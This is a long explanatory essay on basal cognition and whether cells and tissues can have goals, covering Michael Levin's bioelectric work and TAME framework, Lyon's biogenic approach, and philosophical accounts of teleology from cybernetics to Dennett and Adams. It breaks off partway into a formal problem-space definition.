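# Do cells and tissues have goals? Basal cognition and its critics

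## What do biologists claim when they say cells have goals?

Basal cognition is the study of capacities such as memory, learning and decision-making in organisms and tissues without nervous systems. Its subjects include bacteria, slime moulds and plants, as well as the skin and embryonic cells of animals with brains. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University and the field's best-known advocate, holds that cells and tissues pursue goals, and that biologists should say so without quotation marks. Some of his critics think this takes a metaphor too far. Others think that no experiment could count against it. Much of the disagreement is about what it would mean for a cell to have a goal.

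### One worm, two descriptions

The planarian, a small freshwater flatworm, can regrow its whole body from a piece, a process biologists call regeneration. If the worm is cut in half, the front half grows a tail and the back half grows a head. Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems* reports that after a week there are two healthy worms. In the Templeton Foundation's *intelligence without a brain*, Levin says the record is about 275 pieces from one worm, each of which regrows exactly what it lacks. Growth then stops, so the fragment does not add a second tail.

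A biologist can describe all this without mentioning goals or a finished worm. The cut exposes cells to new signals, and the signals change which genes those cells switch on. The products of those genes make cells divide, move, stick together or change type. The new tissue then alters the signals, until nothing drives further growth.

In the description with goals, the tissue holds some record of the correct anatomy, and the cells detect how far the present shape differs from it and act to reduce the difference. They stop because the difference is gone. Levin, Keijzer and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering cognitive similarities and differences, conservation and innovation*, draw the same contrast for how bodies develop in general. They write that the usual account runs one way, from gene activity through proteins and physical forces to shape. They favour a closed loop with a setpoint, the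 stored value that a feedback system compares with its present state and acts to restore, because embryos reach the normal result from abnormal starts. Each half of a divided early mammalian embryo can become a complete twin, and two merged embryos develop into a single normal animal.

Accounts with and without goal words can both include feedback, such as new tissue changing the signals around it. The goal description adds the claim that something in the tissue represents the finished shape, and only experiments can show whether anything does.

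Every cell moves ions (charged atoms) across its outer membrane, which maintains a voltage between its inside and its outside. The resting voltage is the value when the cell is not firing an electrical signal. Skin cells have a resting voltage, as neurons do, and the distribution of these voltages across a tissue is its bioelectric pattern. In planarians, Levin found different voltages at the head and tail ends, and when he shifted them with drugs, he got worms that regrew with two heads. Neighbouring cells affect one another's voltage partly through gap junctions, channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly from cell to cell. Each cell also has a gene regulatory network, a set of genes whose products switch other genes in the set on and off. Skin cells and gut cells carry the same genes and differ largely in which ones these networks keep active.

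### Where the field came from

The idea is more than a century old. In 1906 the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings published *Behavior of the Lower Organisms*, a book about protozoa and other simple creatures. He thought their behaviour could teach us a good deal about the behaviour of higher animals, including humans. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, names Jennings as a forerunner, along with the biochemist Daniel Koshland, who used the way bacteria swim toward or away from chemicals as a model for studying behaviour in general.

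Pamela Lyon, an Australian scholar of cognition, has done more than anyone to turn this into a research programme. She objects that students of cognition keep measuring other species against humans. Physiologists studying respiration followed the evidence to chemistry that all animals share, rather than asking how closely other species' breathing resembles ours. In Lyon's terms, the anthropogenic approach starts from the human mind and works down, while the biogenic approach starts from the general facts of biology and works up.

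She defines biological cognition as the sensory and other information-processing mechanisms an organism uses to become familiar with its environment, value it and interact with it to meet "existential goals", the most basic being survival, growth and reproduction. She argues that bacteria have at least eight such capacities: sensing, valence (assigning a positive or negative value to the present situation), behaviour, memory, learning, anticipation, communication, and the integration of several signals at once, which she equates with decision-making.

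Each of these words has a broad biological sense and a narrow human one, and Lyon sets the two side by side. Some of her pairs, reworded:

| Capacity | Broad biological sense | Narrow human sense |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeping information about a state of affairs for some length of time | Keeping information detached in space and time from the immediate stimulus |
| Learning | Change of behaviour through experience | Classical conditioning; changing the rules that govern behaviour |
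| Anticipation | Change of behaviour on the expectation that one event follows another | Expectation from past experience that the agent may be aware of; planning |
| Motivation | Implicit goals that arise from the conditions of staying alive | Goals that are explicit to the agent |
| Normativity | Detecting errors and correcting behaviour | Assigning value by experience, motivation or convention |
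| Awareness | Orienting to a stimulus; selective attention | Reflexive awareness; what it is like to be that creature |

Much of the public argument stems from the difference between the senses of "goal" in these columns. A reader who takes "goal" in the right-hand sense will think Lyon is claiming far more about bacteria than her evidence could support. But she does mean her claim seriously. She writes that the cognitive vocabulary of microbiologists is "not wholly metaphorical", because the processes they study count as cognitive when they occur in animals more like us.

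Goals appear in Lyon's definition as the ends that the eight capacities serve, not as one of the capacities. The definition therefore cannot be evidence that bacteria have goals, because anyone who accepts it has already granted that they do.

Scientific American credits Lyon with coining the field's name in 2018. Three years later, a double issue of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* served as something like its manifesto. In the introduction, *Reframing cognition*, Lyon, Keijzer and colleagues (2021) ask the cognitive sciences to follow the other life sciences and study how organisms on the lower branches of the evolutionary tree exploit their surroundings and avoid harm. They expect the answer to help explain how later organisms do it. The first part of the issue covers single cells, and the second covers plants and animals. In the preface to the second part, Levin and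 his co-editors offer a longer list than Lyon's eight, including problem-solving, generalisation and goal-directedness among the operations that researchers have observed in living things without neurons. As further evidence, they note that ion channels, neurotransmitters and the proteins of the synapse (the junction between two neurons) also occur in the closest single-celled relatives of animals, and many of them in plants. This is good evidence about ancestry but weaker evidence about cognition, since a protein that helps neurons communicate may do a different job in a cell that lives alone.

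Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, give a sympathetic but detached account of the programme. Philosophers have usually asked where cognition begins by first proposing a criterion for it, but each criterion has led to disputes that required further criteria. Basal cognition researchers skip this step and look for early versions of particular capacities. The drawback, Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims explain, is that the programme's toolkit of capacities is a list of things to be explained. Including "memory" or "goal-directedness" identifies what researchers should investigate, but they still have to find the mechanism. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims expect such searches to become a routine part of comparative research, but doubt they will bring the paradigm shift that some proponents announce.

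The boldest statement about goals is *Cognition all the way down* (Levin and Dennett, 2020), an essay in the magazine *Aeon*. Levin and Dennett point out that biologists tell students that antibodies seek things and cells work out where they are, then insist that none of this is really so, even though thinking that way has often led them to insights. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, had long written about this habit. He and Levin think the caution has become too restrictive. They compare it to behaviourism, the school of psychology that confined itself to observable behaviour and so, in their view, kept psychologists from seeing hopes, plans and fears in what they measured. They argue that engineers have had a science of purposeful mechanisms, with no mysticism in it, since the cybernetics of the 1940s and '50s, and that biologists should catch up.

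Levin and Dennett's essay grades agents by the size of their goals. In a passage that Mind Matters (2020) reproduces, a single cell's goals are about as big as the cell, with little memory or anticipation behind them, while tissues, brains and ant colonies can pursue larger ones. Levin and Dennett also admit that talk of agents "is risky, but the payoff in insight can be large", a sentence that the blog post *Why Imagining "Cognition All the Way Down" Does Nothing to Explain Morphogenesis* (2022) attacks. A more sympathetic blogger, in the discussion under *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), wonders whether an occasional disclaimer would really do biologists any harm. Levin and Dennett answer that it would lose them hypotheses, because somebody who has ruled out goals in advance will not look for a stored target. That may well be right about how research works, and it could be right even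 if no cell has ever had a goal.

### Four readings of one sentence

The sentence "this tissue has the goal of making a whole worm" can mean at least four different things, and people on both sides of the debate switch between them without saying so.

On the literal reading, a tissue has a goal in the same sense as an animal does, though to a lesser degree, regardless of who is observing. This would be true if the facts that give a dog or a person goals also held, in some simpler form, of the tissue. Lyon is close to this view, and so are Levin and Dennett when they reject the division between "real" human goals and "as if" goals everywhere else. It is hard to say what those facts might be. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, quoted in Quanta Magazine (2026), understands agency as the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own. A hare that darts left to escape a fox plausibly has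 such reasons, but it is much less obvious that a strip of flatworm does.

On the weaker, control-theory reading, a tissue has a goal if feedback returns it to some state after a disturbance, whether or not it has a mind. Cyberneticists and engineers use the word this way, and Levin's own definition of goal-directedness, which the Templeton Foundation quotes, has the same form: a "feedback system that operates to maximize some specific state of affairs".

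On the observer-relative reading, the sentence is true if an observer can best predict and control the tissue by treating it as having that goal. This reading is modeled on Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, turns the strategy into an engineering test. Experimenters try several ways of changing what a system does, and they should decide how much agency to ascribe to it based on which kind of intervention works most efficiently.

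The last reading is heuristic. It holds that goal talk helps researchers find mechanisms and describes nothing beyond them. It is true if goal talk does help. The biologists in the opening paragraphs of Levin and Dennett's essay hold this view more or less without argument.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose researchers traced all of flatworm regeneration to a one-way cascade of gene activity that stops on its own. The control-theory claim would then be false, but the observer-relative claim would still be true if surgeons got the best results by treating the tissue as though it aimed at a complete body. A thermostat, by contrast, passes the control-theory test, but nobody thinks it wants a warm room the way a cat does.

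Levin's writing draws on all four readings. In the 2022 paper, he says we should drop the quotation marks because there is no absolute difference between a system that knows and one that merely "knows". He thinks systems differ in how much such terms improve a model of them. Dropping the marks sounds literal, but this reason for doing so is observer-relative. He also argues from gradualism: evolution links every thinking creature to simpler ancestors by small steps, and bioengineers can now build hybrids between any creature with supposedly true preferences and any without, so looking for the line between them is hopeless. He seems right about the line, but this doesn't tell us which side a cell is on, since a gradual change can still have clear cases at either end, as day and night do. Elsewhere in the paper, Levin allows that readers can explore his hypotheses about bioelectric networks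 without accepting the "minds everywhere" part, which is all the heuristic reading requires. Levin and Watson's *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (2025) returns to the stronger language, with the phrase "goal-driven intentional living agents".

In *Collective intelligence*, McMillen and Levin (2024) argue that a cognitive term must be justified by the prediction, control and new research it makes possible, which few scientists would dispute. They add that if tools normally reserved for brains prove fruitful for a biofilm or a regenerating limb, scientists must treat that system as a bona fide subject of behavioural science. This second step matters most, because it moves from the usefulness of a term to something close to a literal claim. A critic can accept every experiment and still reject it. Traffic engineers, for example, make good predictions with the mathematics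 of fluids without concluding that cars are a liquid. McMillen and Levin reply that a human brain, examined particle by particle, also shows only chemistry and no goals. If the success of goal-based explanation is not what entitles us to say that people have goals, the critic must explain what does.

### Goals without consciousness

In all four readings, a goal concerns what a system does or how best to explain it, so none of them implies that a cell feels anything. Consciousness here means felt experience, the "what it is like" in the last row of Lyon's table.

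Levin's main papers focus on cognitive function rather than consciousness. The 2022 paper returns to consciousness only at the end, to sketch some implications. McMillen and Levin make no claims about first-person experience in groups of cells, and they deny that the capacities they describe match human ones in degree. *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020) quotes the 2020 essay's comparison of cells to "idiot savants" with no insight into their own talents. Dennett's general phrase for this condition was "competence without comprehension". Levin's vocabulary still invites misunderstanding, because he uses "minds" as another name for embodied cognitive systems, and many readers will take a mind to be something that has experiences.

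Other researchers go further. The psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant biologist František Baluška hold that every living cell is sentient, meaning that it has some minimal form of felt experience. Baluška and Miller (2018), in *Senomic view of the cell*, suggest that the evolutionary forerunners of synapses might underlie a "primordial sentience" of proto-feelings and proto-consciousness. Their caution is warranted, because a flatworm fragment that grows back to the right shape and stops is evidence of control, and an experimenter would see the same result whether or not the cells felt anything.

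## What makes a system goal-directed rather than merely stable?

A marble dropped into a bowl settles at the bottom wherever it starts, and rolls back if nudged. Hardly anyone thinks it is trying to get there. The bottom is an attractor, a state toward which a system's dynamics carry it from many starting points. Flatworm fragments also reach the same result from many starting points, which is a large part of the case for crediting them with a goal. Philosophers disagree about what a system needs beyond an attractor to have a goal.

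Three more cases help to separate their answers. The first is a thermostat, which turns on the heating when a room falls below the set temperature. The second is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims in short runs broken by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It compares the sugar around it now with the amount a moment ago and tumbles less often when the amount is rising, so it drifts toward the source. It does this with an estimated 8,000 receptors and two feedback cycles running at different speeds, according to *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?*, a paper on non-living imitations of such behaviour. The third is a newt that has lost part of a leg. It regrows a foot after a cut at the ankle, or most of the leg after a cut near the hip, and then growth stops.

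### Feedback and flexibility

The modern debate began with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which defended teleology, the explanation of a thing by the end it serves, against the suspicion that it makes future events cause present ones. The paper sorts behaviour in stages. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its response, and purposeful if an observer can interpret it as aimed at some final condition. It is teleological if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the object adjusts what it does next according to the gap between its present state and the goal. A torpedo that homes in on its target meets all three criteria. A clock was made for a purpose, but its movement is not purposeful because it heads for no final condition.

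The marble fails at the first stage, because its energy came from whoever lifted it. Its equation of motion would not have ruled it out. In a bowl of thick oil, a marble at position *x* creeps toward the bottom, *x₀*, at a speed roughly proportional to the distance left:

d*x*/d*t* = −*k*(*x* − *x₀*)

Take a heating and cooling unit whose output is proportional to the gap between the room's temperature, *T*, and the dial setting, *T\**. If the walls leak no heat, the room obeys

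d*T*/d*t* = −*k*(*T* − *T\**)

Equations of the same form describe the heating unit and the marble, but the two systems correct deviations differently. In the heating unit, a sensor detects the gap between the actual and target temperatures and triggers the release of energy from a separate supply. Anyone can change the target by turning the dial. The marble has no sensor or dial, and only the slope brings it back.

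The bacterium probably qualifies as well, since Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow cited an amoeba following a source as an example of feedback without prediction. The fit is slightly awkward because the bacterium compares the present with the recent past rather than with a target amount of sugar. The newt's leg, like the flatworm's new head or tail, qualifies only if something in the tissue detects the difference between the present shape and the finished one.

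The usual complaint about this definition is that it is too broad, since it gives a thermostat a goal. That would not have troubled Rosenblueth and colleagues, who wanted one analysis for machines and organisms. A more awkward problem is that the definition also excludes cases that seem goal-directed. They conceded that a snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim, yet the snake is surely trying to catch the frog. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe a migrating bird that keeps heading for a breeding ground that climate change has ruined. The bird still seems to have a goal, even though no viable breeding site exists to send it a signal.

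Over the following decades, the theorists Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to identify goal-directedness from the overall pattern of a system's behaviour. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* gives a current version of this approach, based on persistence and plasticity. A system shows persistence when it reaches its goal by holding to a course despite disturbances, and plasticity when it reaches the goal by changing course to allow for them. A cheetah chasing a gazelle is an example of both.

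A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side and after any nudge, so returning to the same state is not enough to make a system goal-directed. Sommerhoff and Nagel therefore added that the disturbance and the response must be independent, meaning that the laws of nature alone do not determine one from the other. The marble fails this condition because gravity and the shape of the bowl determine the force on it when it is displaced. In a thermostat or a bacterium, a special mechanism links the response to the disturbance, and that mechanism can break. A thermostat's furnace would stay off in a freezing room if somebody cut the wire, and a bacterium with a broken signalling pathway can still swim but cannot steer.

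Fulda also turns the idea into a test. A system that acts for the sake of a goal would have acted differently if the goal had required it. For example, if the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left. Experimenters can change the circumstances and see whether the means change while the end stays the same. They could block one of the usual steps in the regrowth of a newt's leg and see whether the cells still form a normal leg in another way.

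Fulda's own examples show how broadly this criterion can apply. They include protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids settles into an energetically favourable shape. Physically, this is quite like a marble settling in a very complicated bowl. Fulda adds that the cell needs the right fold and that folding can fail, but then the goal comes from the protein's place in a living cell rather than from its pattern of movement. Self-propelled oil droplets raise a similar problem. They follow chemical gradients much as bacteria do, and a viewer who did not know they were droplets might think they were hunting for food.

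### Where a goal might come from

A thermostat holds a temperature that a person chose, so its purpose is borrowed, like that of a knife made for cutting. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant distinguished this kind of purpose from the intrinsic purpose that living things seem to have. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that feedback theories never explained intrinsic purpose because they leave out the agent whose goal it is. Most later accounts try to find a natural source for intrinsic purpose.

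Biologists after Darwin distinguished goal-directed systems by their history. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomy" for apparent purpose with a natural mechanism behind it, and in 1974 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr defined it as a process or behaviour that owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program. For organisms he meant a genetic program that natural selection had written. The bacterium and the newt qualify because they have genomes, while the marble, governed only by physical law, does not. But Mayr used "program" so broadly that it covered a clock, which had been classed as purposeless in 1943, and even the weight inside a loaded die. Gravity brings a loaded die to rest in a preferred position, so it is hard to see why a marble in a bowl that a potter shaped for that purpose should not count too.

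In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing is for some result if it is there because it produces that result. On this account, the heart is for pumping, not for making a thumping noise, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. Christopher Boorse objected with the example of a broken hose that leaks gas and knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, yet nobody would say this is what the leak is for. Wright's successors, including Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, ruled out such cases by defining a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it.

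The bacterium passes easily, since steering toward food must have helped its ancestors. The newt is a less clear case, because biologists still argue over whether selection favoured limb regrowth itself or whether regrowth is largely a leftover of how embryos build limbs. If it is a leftover, regrowth has no selected function, however reliably it happens. In a well-known thought experiment, lightning assembles a perfect copy of a bacterium out of loose atoms. The copy would swim up the same gradient by the same means, but with no ancestors it would have no selected functions. Some philosophers accept that result, but it seems odd for a creature's goals to depend on facts that make no difference to what it does.

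Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno look instead at how a system keeps itself going now. They call an enzyme or a membrane a constraint because it channels the flow of matter and energy. In a living cell, the membrane holds the enzymes in place and the enzymes make the materials for the membrane, so the constraints produce one another. They call this closure of constraints. For them, an agent is a system that has this closure and also acts on its surroundings in ways that maintain it. A bacterium fits this definition because it finds the food it needs to keep from falling apart. The marble does nothing to maintain itself, and a thermostat doesn't need the house to be warm in order to last.

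This account creates a problem for Levin's claims about tissues. Every living cell maintains itself, so a skin cell has a goal, but that goal is to stay alive, not to make a leg. The regrown leg benefits the newt, so if anything has the goal of regrowing it, the newt does. The account also doesn't easily explain behaviour that fails to maintain the organism or cell performing it, such as reproduction in species whose parents die from it, or the programmed death of cells in a developing hand.

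Barandiaran and Rama belong to the same tradition but want more from a goal. They give two reasons why it cannot simply be an attractor. If it were, no agent could fail, because whatever state it ended in would be the goal by definition, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be death. Goals also stop attracting once an agent reaches them, as the desire for a drink goes away after a drink. So they set three requirements:

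- The agent must start an action in relation to the goal.
- While acting, it must be able to make up for disturbances or switch to another strategy.
- It must finish in a way that depends on the goal, by moving on after success, or by persisting, adjusting or giving up after failure. Blind repetition does not count.

They base these requirements on a web of habits that nervous systems and muscles make possible. A bacterium has standards to meet, since its metabolism can go well or badly, but neither it nor a leg stump has behavioural goals in their sense.

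In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea (2021) argue that all goal-directed things, living things and artefacts alike, are guided by something larger that surrounds them, which they call a field. They blame Aristotle for the idea that living things carry their ends inside them while artefacts get theirs from a maker. *Field goals*, a conference abstract on the theory, gives the examples of a sunflower in the sun's rays and a driverless car following satellite signals. The bacterium's field would be the cloud of sugar around it, and the field for the cells of the newt's stump would be the chemical and electrical signals that extend across the whole wound.

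The marble also sits inside something larger that directs it. McShea (2016) partly answers this in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, arguing that goal-directedness appears when a thing is partly free to wander and partly under direction. The marble has very little freedom. But McShea treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, and the theory's supporters apply it broadly. In an essay quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, they claim that it "even explains falling rocks". McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, concludes that most evolutionary trends are goal-directed to some degree.

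The theory predicts that directed movement should stop without the field. The mallow *Lavatera cretica* seems to be a counterexample. Its leaves turn at night to face the coming sunrise, and they keep doing so for several days when they cannot track the sun. A field theorist could answer that another field, inside the plant, surrounds the cells that move the leaf. That may be true, but if theorists can always find another field after the first one has gone, the prediction is of little use.

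### Purpose as a way of predicting

Daniel Dennett thought that if we can successfully predict a system's behavior by treating it as having goals, there is no further fact about whether it really has them. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts its behavior from its materials and the laws of nature. One who takes the design stance assumes it will work as designed, and one who takes the intentional stance assumes it will act rationally to get what it wants.

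Dennett himself raised the objection that one could predict a lectern's behaviour perfectly by saying that it wants to stay where it is. He answered that this adds nothing to what we already knew about lecterns. The same is true of the marble. He accepted a thermostat as a borderline case at the bottom of the scale.

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explained why he did not regard such goals as fictions. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing them one by one, even if it gets a few of them wrong. Someone who tracked every molecule in a cheetah could predict its path but would miss the pattern that "it is after the gazelle" captures in five words. The pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it. Observers can still choose among patterns, depending on how much error they will accept for a shorter description.

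We can say that the bacterium is looking for food, or that it tumbles less when certain receptors detect a rise in concentration. The second description is nearly as short, and it also predicts that *E. coli* will swim toward some chemicals that its receptors bind but that it cannot digest. The food description needs an exception for these chemicals. The case for saying that the newt's leg has a goal may be stronger, because nobody has a comparably short description of the mechanism to replace "it regrows what is missing". If biologists found one, the case would become much weaker, even though the leg's cells would not have changed.

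Kant was more cautious still. He thought we have to judge organisms as if each part were both a means and an end for the others, because otherwise we could make no sense of how they grow, repair themselves and reproduce. For Kant, this principle guides how we study a newt, but we can never know that nature contains such a purpose. Some recent work on plants takes a similar line. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, suggests that treating plants as cognitive may be more useful for investigating their abilities and causes than for settling whether they really are cognitive. Colaço (2022) defends such research in *Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren't cognitive*.

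The weakness of this position is that it doesn't explain why asking what a part is for is a useful guide to inquiry. The question leads to discoveries about newts but not about marbles, presumably because newts have some property that marbles lack.

### Representations that can be wrong

The philosopher Fred Adams thinks that nearly everyone in this debate is discussing something other than cognition. In a 2018 paper, "Cognition Wars", he argues that cognition requires internal states that have meanings that can be true or false and that present a thing under some aspect. Sensing carries information, but only thinking has this finer kind of content. Someone who senses that a room is getting warmer also senses a rise in the average energy of its molecules, because these are the same thing. But someone can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules.

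Adams thinks plants and bacteria have only information. He thinks a plant that folds its leaves in the cold does nothing more impressive than a garage door that stops when its sensor detects something in the way. On his view, biologists who say that such organisms learn, decide or choose must mean something different from what we mean when we say it of a person. The same objection would extend to "memory". He doesn't object to using the intentional stance as a heuristic, only to presenting its claims as true.

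Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, grants that cognition must be about something but denies that it needs concepts. Cognitive scientists study many abilities that don't require them. For example, a baseball fielder can catch a fly ball by moving so that it holds steady in view, without thinking about where it will land. Sims proposes a continuum from strong intentionality, which includes beliefs about things as distant as spiders on another continent, to weak intentionality, which consists of internal states that prepare an organism to act on what is coming. Even weak intentionality requires the organism to use resources now to protect its stability later, so holding a steady state is not enough.

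When glucose, their preferred sugar, starts to run low, some wild yeasts begin making the proteins they need to digest another sugar, galactose. They do this before they need the proteins, even though making them takes energy. If the dip was brief and glucose is still plentiful, Sims counts the response as a misrepresentation. His account therefore includes states that can be wrong, which is half of what Adams asked for.

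It does not give him the other half. When *E. coli* swims toward something it cannot digest, it is hard to say whether it has mistaken the chemical for food or correctly detected whatever binds its receptors. Its behaviour does not seem to favour either reading, as Adams would expect of a system without aspects. Sims also describes *E. coli* as predicting more glucose in a particular direction, but the tumbling mechanism does not pick directions, so this description credits the bacterium with more than the facts require.

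Still, Adams may be wrong to require representations. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, accuse him of confusing a capacity with one theory of how it works. Whether a plant anticipates the sunrise is a separate question from whether it uses representations to do so. Defining anticipation as requiring representations would rule out theories of cognition without representations before anyone has done an experiment. This seems a fair point about anticipation and learning. Adams's demand is much more plausible for goals in the full sense, the kind Anna has when she wants water and not beer, because wanting water is not the same as wanting H₂O.

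The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle yields a more permissive account, which Sims uses to explain the weak end of his continuum. An organism's body and behaviour embody a statistical model of the sensory states that its kind usually meets, so a fish in effect expects to be in water. The surprise of a sensory state is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, and free energy is never smaller than the surprise. A system that keeps its free energy low therefore stays in its expected states, so one can describe it as pursuing them. The objection is that this covers almost anything that persists. A stone also stays within a narrow range of states, and with hindsight anyone can write down a model on which those states are the expected ones, as they can for the marble at the bottom of the bowl. Defenders can require, as Sims does, that the system act to bring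 about its expected states, but then this requirement, rather than low free energy, distinguishes the bacterium from the marble.

### How the verdicts differ

| Account | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat | Bacterium | Regrowing newt leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | No | Yes | Yes | If cells register the gap from a finished leg |
| Persistence and plasticity, with independence | No | Yes | Yes | If growth finds other routes when blocked |
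| Teleonomy | No | Yes, for Mayr | Yes | Yes |
| Selected effects | No | Only through its designer | Yes | If selection favoured regrowth |
| Self-maintenance (Mossio and Moreno) | No | No | Yes | The goal is the newt's |
| Three requirements (Barandiaran and Rama) | No | No | No | No |
| Surrounding field | Slightly | Yes | Yes | If a field directs the cells |
| Intentional stance | No | Barely | If "seeking food" out-predicts the mechanism | The same test |
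| Kant | No | Borrowed purpose | As if | As if |
| Representation (Adams) | No | No | No | No |
| Weak intentionality (Sims) | No | No | Yes | At most the newt's |
| Free energy, without an action requirement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Almost everyone denies that the marble is goal-directed, but their reasons differ, and those reasons affect how they classify the other cases. Those who exclude the marble because it lacks a control mechanism have to count the thermostat as goal-directed. Those who exclude it because it has nothing at stake also exclude the thermostat, but they find the newt's leg hard to classify because the newt can live without it. Adams excludes all four because none of them has thoughts. Two biologists could therefore agree on every fact about *E. coli* and still disagree about whether it has goals, and further experiments on it would not settle the disagreement.

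Some of the accounts raise questions that experiments can answer. To test for feedback, experimenters can look for the signal that carries the error and see whether altering it changes where growth stops. To test for plasticity, they can interfere with the usual route to an outcome and see whether the system still reaches it. They can test the intentional stance by comparing its predictions with those of other approaches. The selected-effects account needs evidence about ancestors, which comparisons between species can supply. Sims says it is an empirical question which organisms invest in their future stability.

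The other accounts leave much less to discover about whether a cell is goal-directed. By Mossio and Moreno's standard, knowing that the cell is alive is enough. An experiment could not confirm Kant's principle, and without an action requirement the free-energy description fits whatever the cell does. Adams's requirement concerns a matter of fact, but it is hard to think of an experiment that would show under what aspect a bacterium takes its sugar.

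## How does Michael Levin's framework measure a cell's goals?

*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) presents a framework, TAME, in which researchers have to find out by experiment how much agency a system has, because neither its material nor its origin in evolution or engineering settles the question. Levin uses "self" for anything that can pursue goals, hold memories and respond to rewards on a larger scale than any of its parts. For example, a rat can learn that pressing a lever brings food, although none of its cells both touches the lever and digests the food. Selves in this sense could include bacteria, limbs and people, so Levin needs a way to compare their goals.

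### The size of a goal

Levin measures a system's goals by its cognitive light cone, the extent in space and time of the largest goal it can pursue. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything that light could reach from it and everything from which light could have reached it. Levin (2019) introduced the cognitive version as a diagram in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*. Time runs up the vertical axis from past to future, with the present in the middle. The horizontal axis shows distance from the organism, with the three dimensions of space reduced to one. The outline of a creature's cone depends on how far back it remembers, how far ahead it anticipates, and how far away it tries to affect things.

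In Levin's diagram, a tick has a small outline near the centre. A dog remembers a good deal, but it can't care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. Human memory covers about a century, and people plan decades ahead, sometimes for the whole planet.

In 2019 the boundary included what an organism could sense. By 2022 Levin had separated sensing from goals, and the distances on the diagram represented only the size of goals. This seems an improvement, because someone can see distant stars without having any plans for them, and people work for causes that will succeed only after they die. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) use sugar to compare the goals of bacteria and people. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, but people can also buy sugar for a cake or try to stabilise world food prices over the coming century.

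Pezzulo and Levin also add dimensions to the cone, such as the variety of means a system can use, and warn that the dimensions need not increase together. A honey bee, for example, can navigate over long distances but may not look far ahead in time. They give a single cell a cone a few micrometres wide and a few minutes long. Cells that share electrical signals can form a network with a much larger goal, such as rebuilding a whole limb, as an axolotl (a kind of salamander) does after injury.

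It is harder to say how to measure this. Levin calls the diagram semi-quantitative and concedes that identifying a system's goals takes real empirical work. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) later defines the cone as the region of space and time in which a state of affairs can prompt corrective action. This suggests that experimenters could measure the cone by disturbing things farther and farther from a system and recording where it stops trying to correct them.

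Levin's light cone diagram would work well for a dog. It works less well for an axolotl regrowing a limb, because each cell near the wound responds only to nearby signals, yet together the cells produce the limb. The cone is centimetres wide and weeks long if the limb is the cells' goal, but no cone is much bigger than a cell if the limb is only the result of many small responses. The diagram can therefore show the size of a goal only after someone has established that the goal exists.

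### From rewiring to argument

Persuadability ranks systems by the best way to change what they do. Levin marks four points along the scale:

- A mechanical clock changes its behaviour only if someone rewires or rebuilds it, which takes detailed knowledge of how it works.
- A thermostat has a setpoint. Someone who can find and change the setpoint does not need to know how the system will reach the new value.
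- An animal such as a dog can learn. The trainer supplies rewards and punishments, and the animal alters its own goals by means that the trainer need not understand.
- A person can change course after hearing a good argument, which costs the speaker almost no energy.

The less an experimenter has to know to get a result, the further along the scale a system belongs. Levin's example is teaching a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. We may not be able to do this by controlling individual neurons in our lifetimes, but a trainer can do it without knowing anything about neurons. A system can also be placed too high on the scale. We do not say that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because thermodynamics already explains what it does, and a theory of thermos cognition would not help anyone build a better thermos.

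Levin and Resnik write that experimenters can persuade electrically connected cells by modifying the information stored in them. Taken at face value, this means changing a setpoint, which puts the tissue level with a thermostat on the scale, although the word "persuade" makes it sound much closer to a person. To rank with the pigeon, a tissue would have to respond to training.

Levin and Resnik also suggest comparing the information and effort put into an intervention with its result. They cite an experiment in which one day of treatment started a vertebrate leg regrowing over a year and a half. But things without goals often turn a small cause into a large effect, as when one match burns down a forest. Levin and Resnik can answer that even the lowest degree of intelligence requires persistence and plasticity, and that plasticity includes having a goal that someone can change, which a fire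 does not have. That answer seems right, but it means that low effort is only a hint that a system has a target, which experimenters still have to find.

### Putting a number on it

The most precise version of the framework dates from 2025. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, take from William James the idea that intelligence means reaching a fixed goal by variable means. They combine it with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 account of human problem-solving as a search through a space of possible states. Such a space need not be physical. A growing embryo, for example, moves through a space of possible body shapes. Chis-Ciure and Levin define a problem space as a list of five things,

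*P* = ⟨*S*, *O*, *C*, *E*, *H*⟩

and fill in the list for a crawling amoeba and for a flatworm adapting to barium, a poison that destroys its head:

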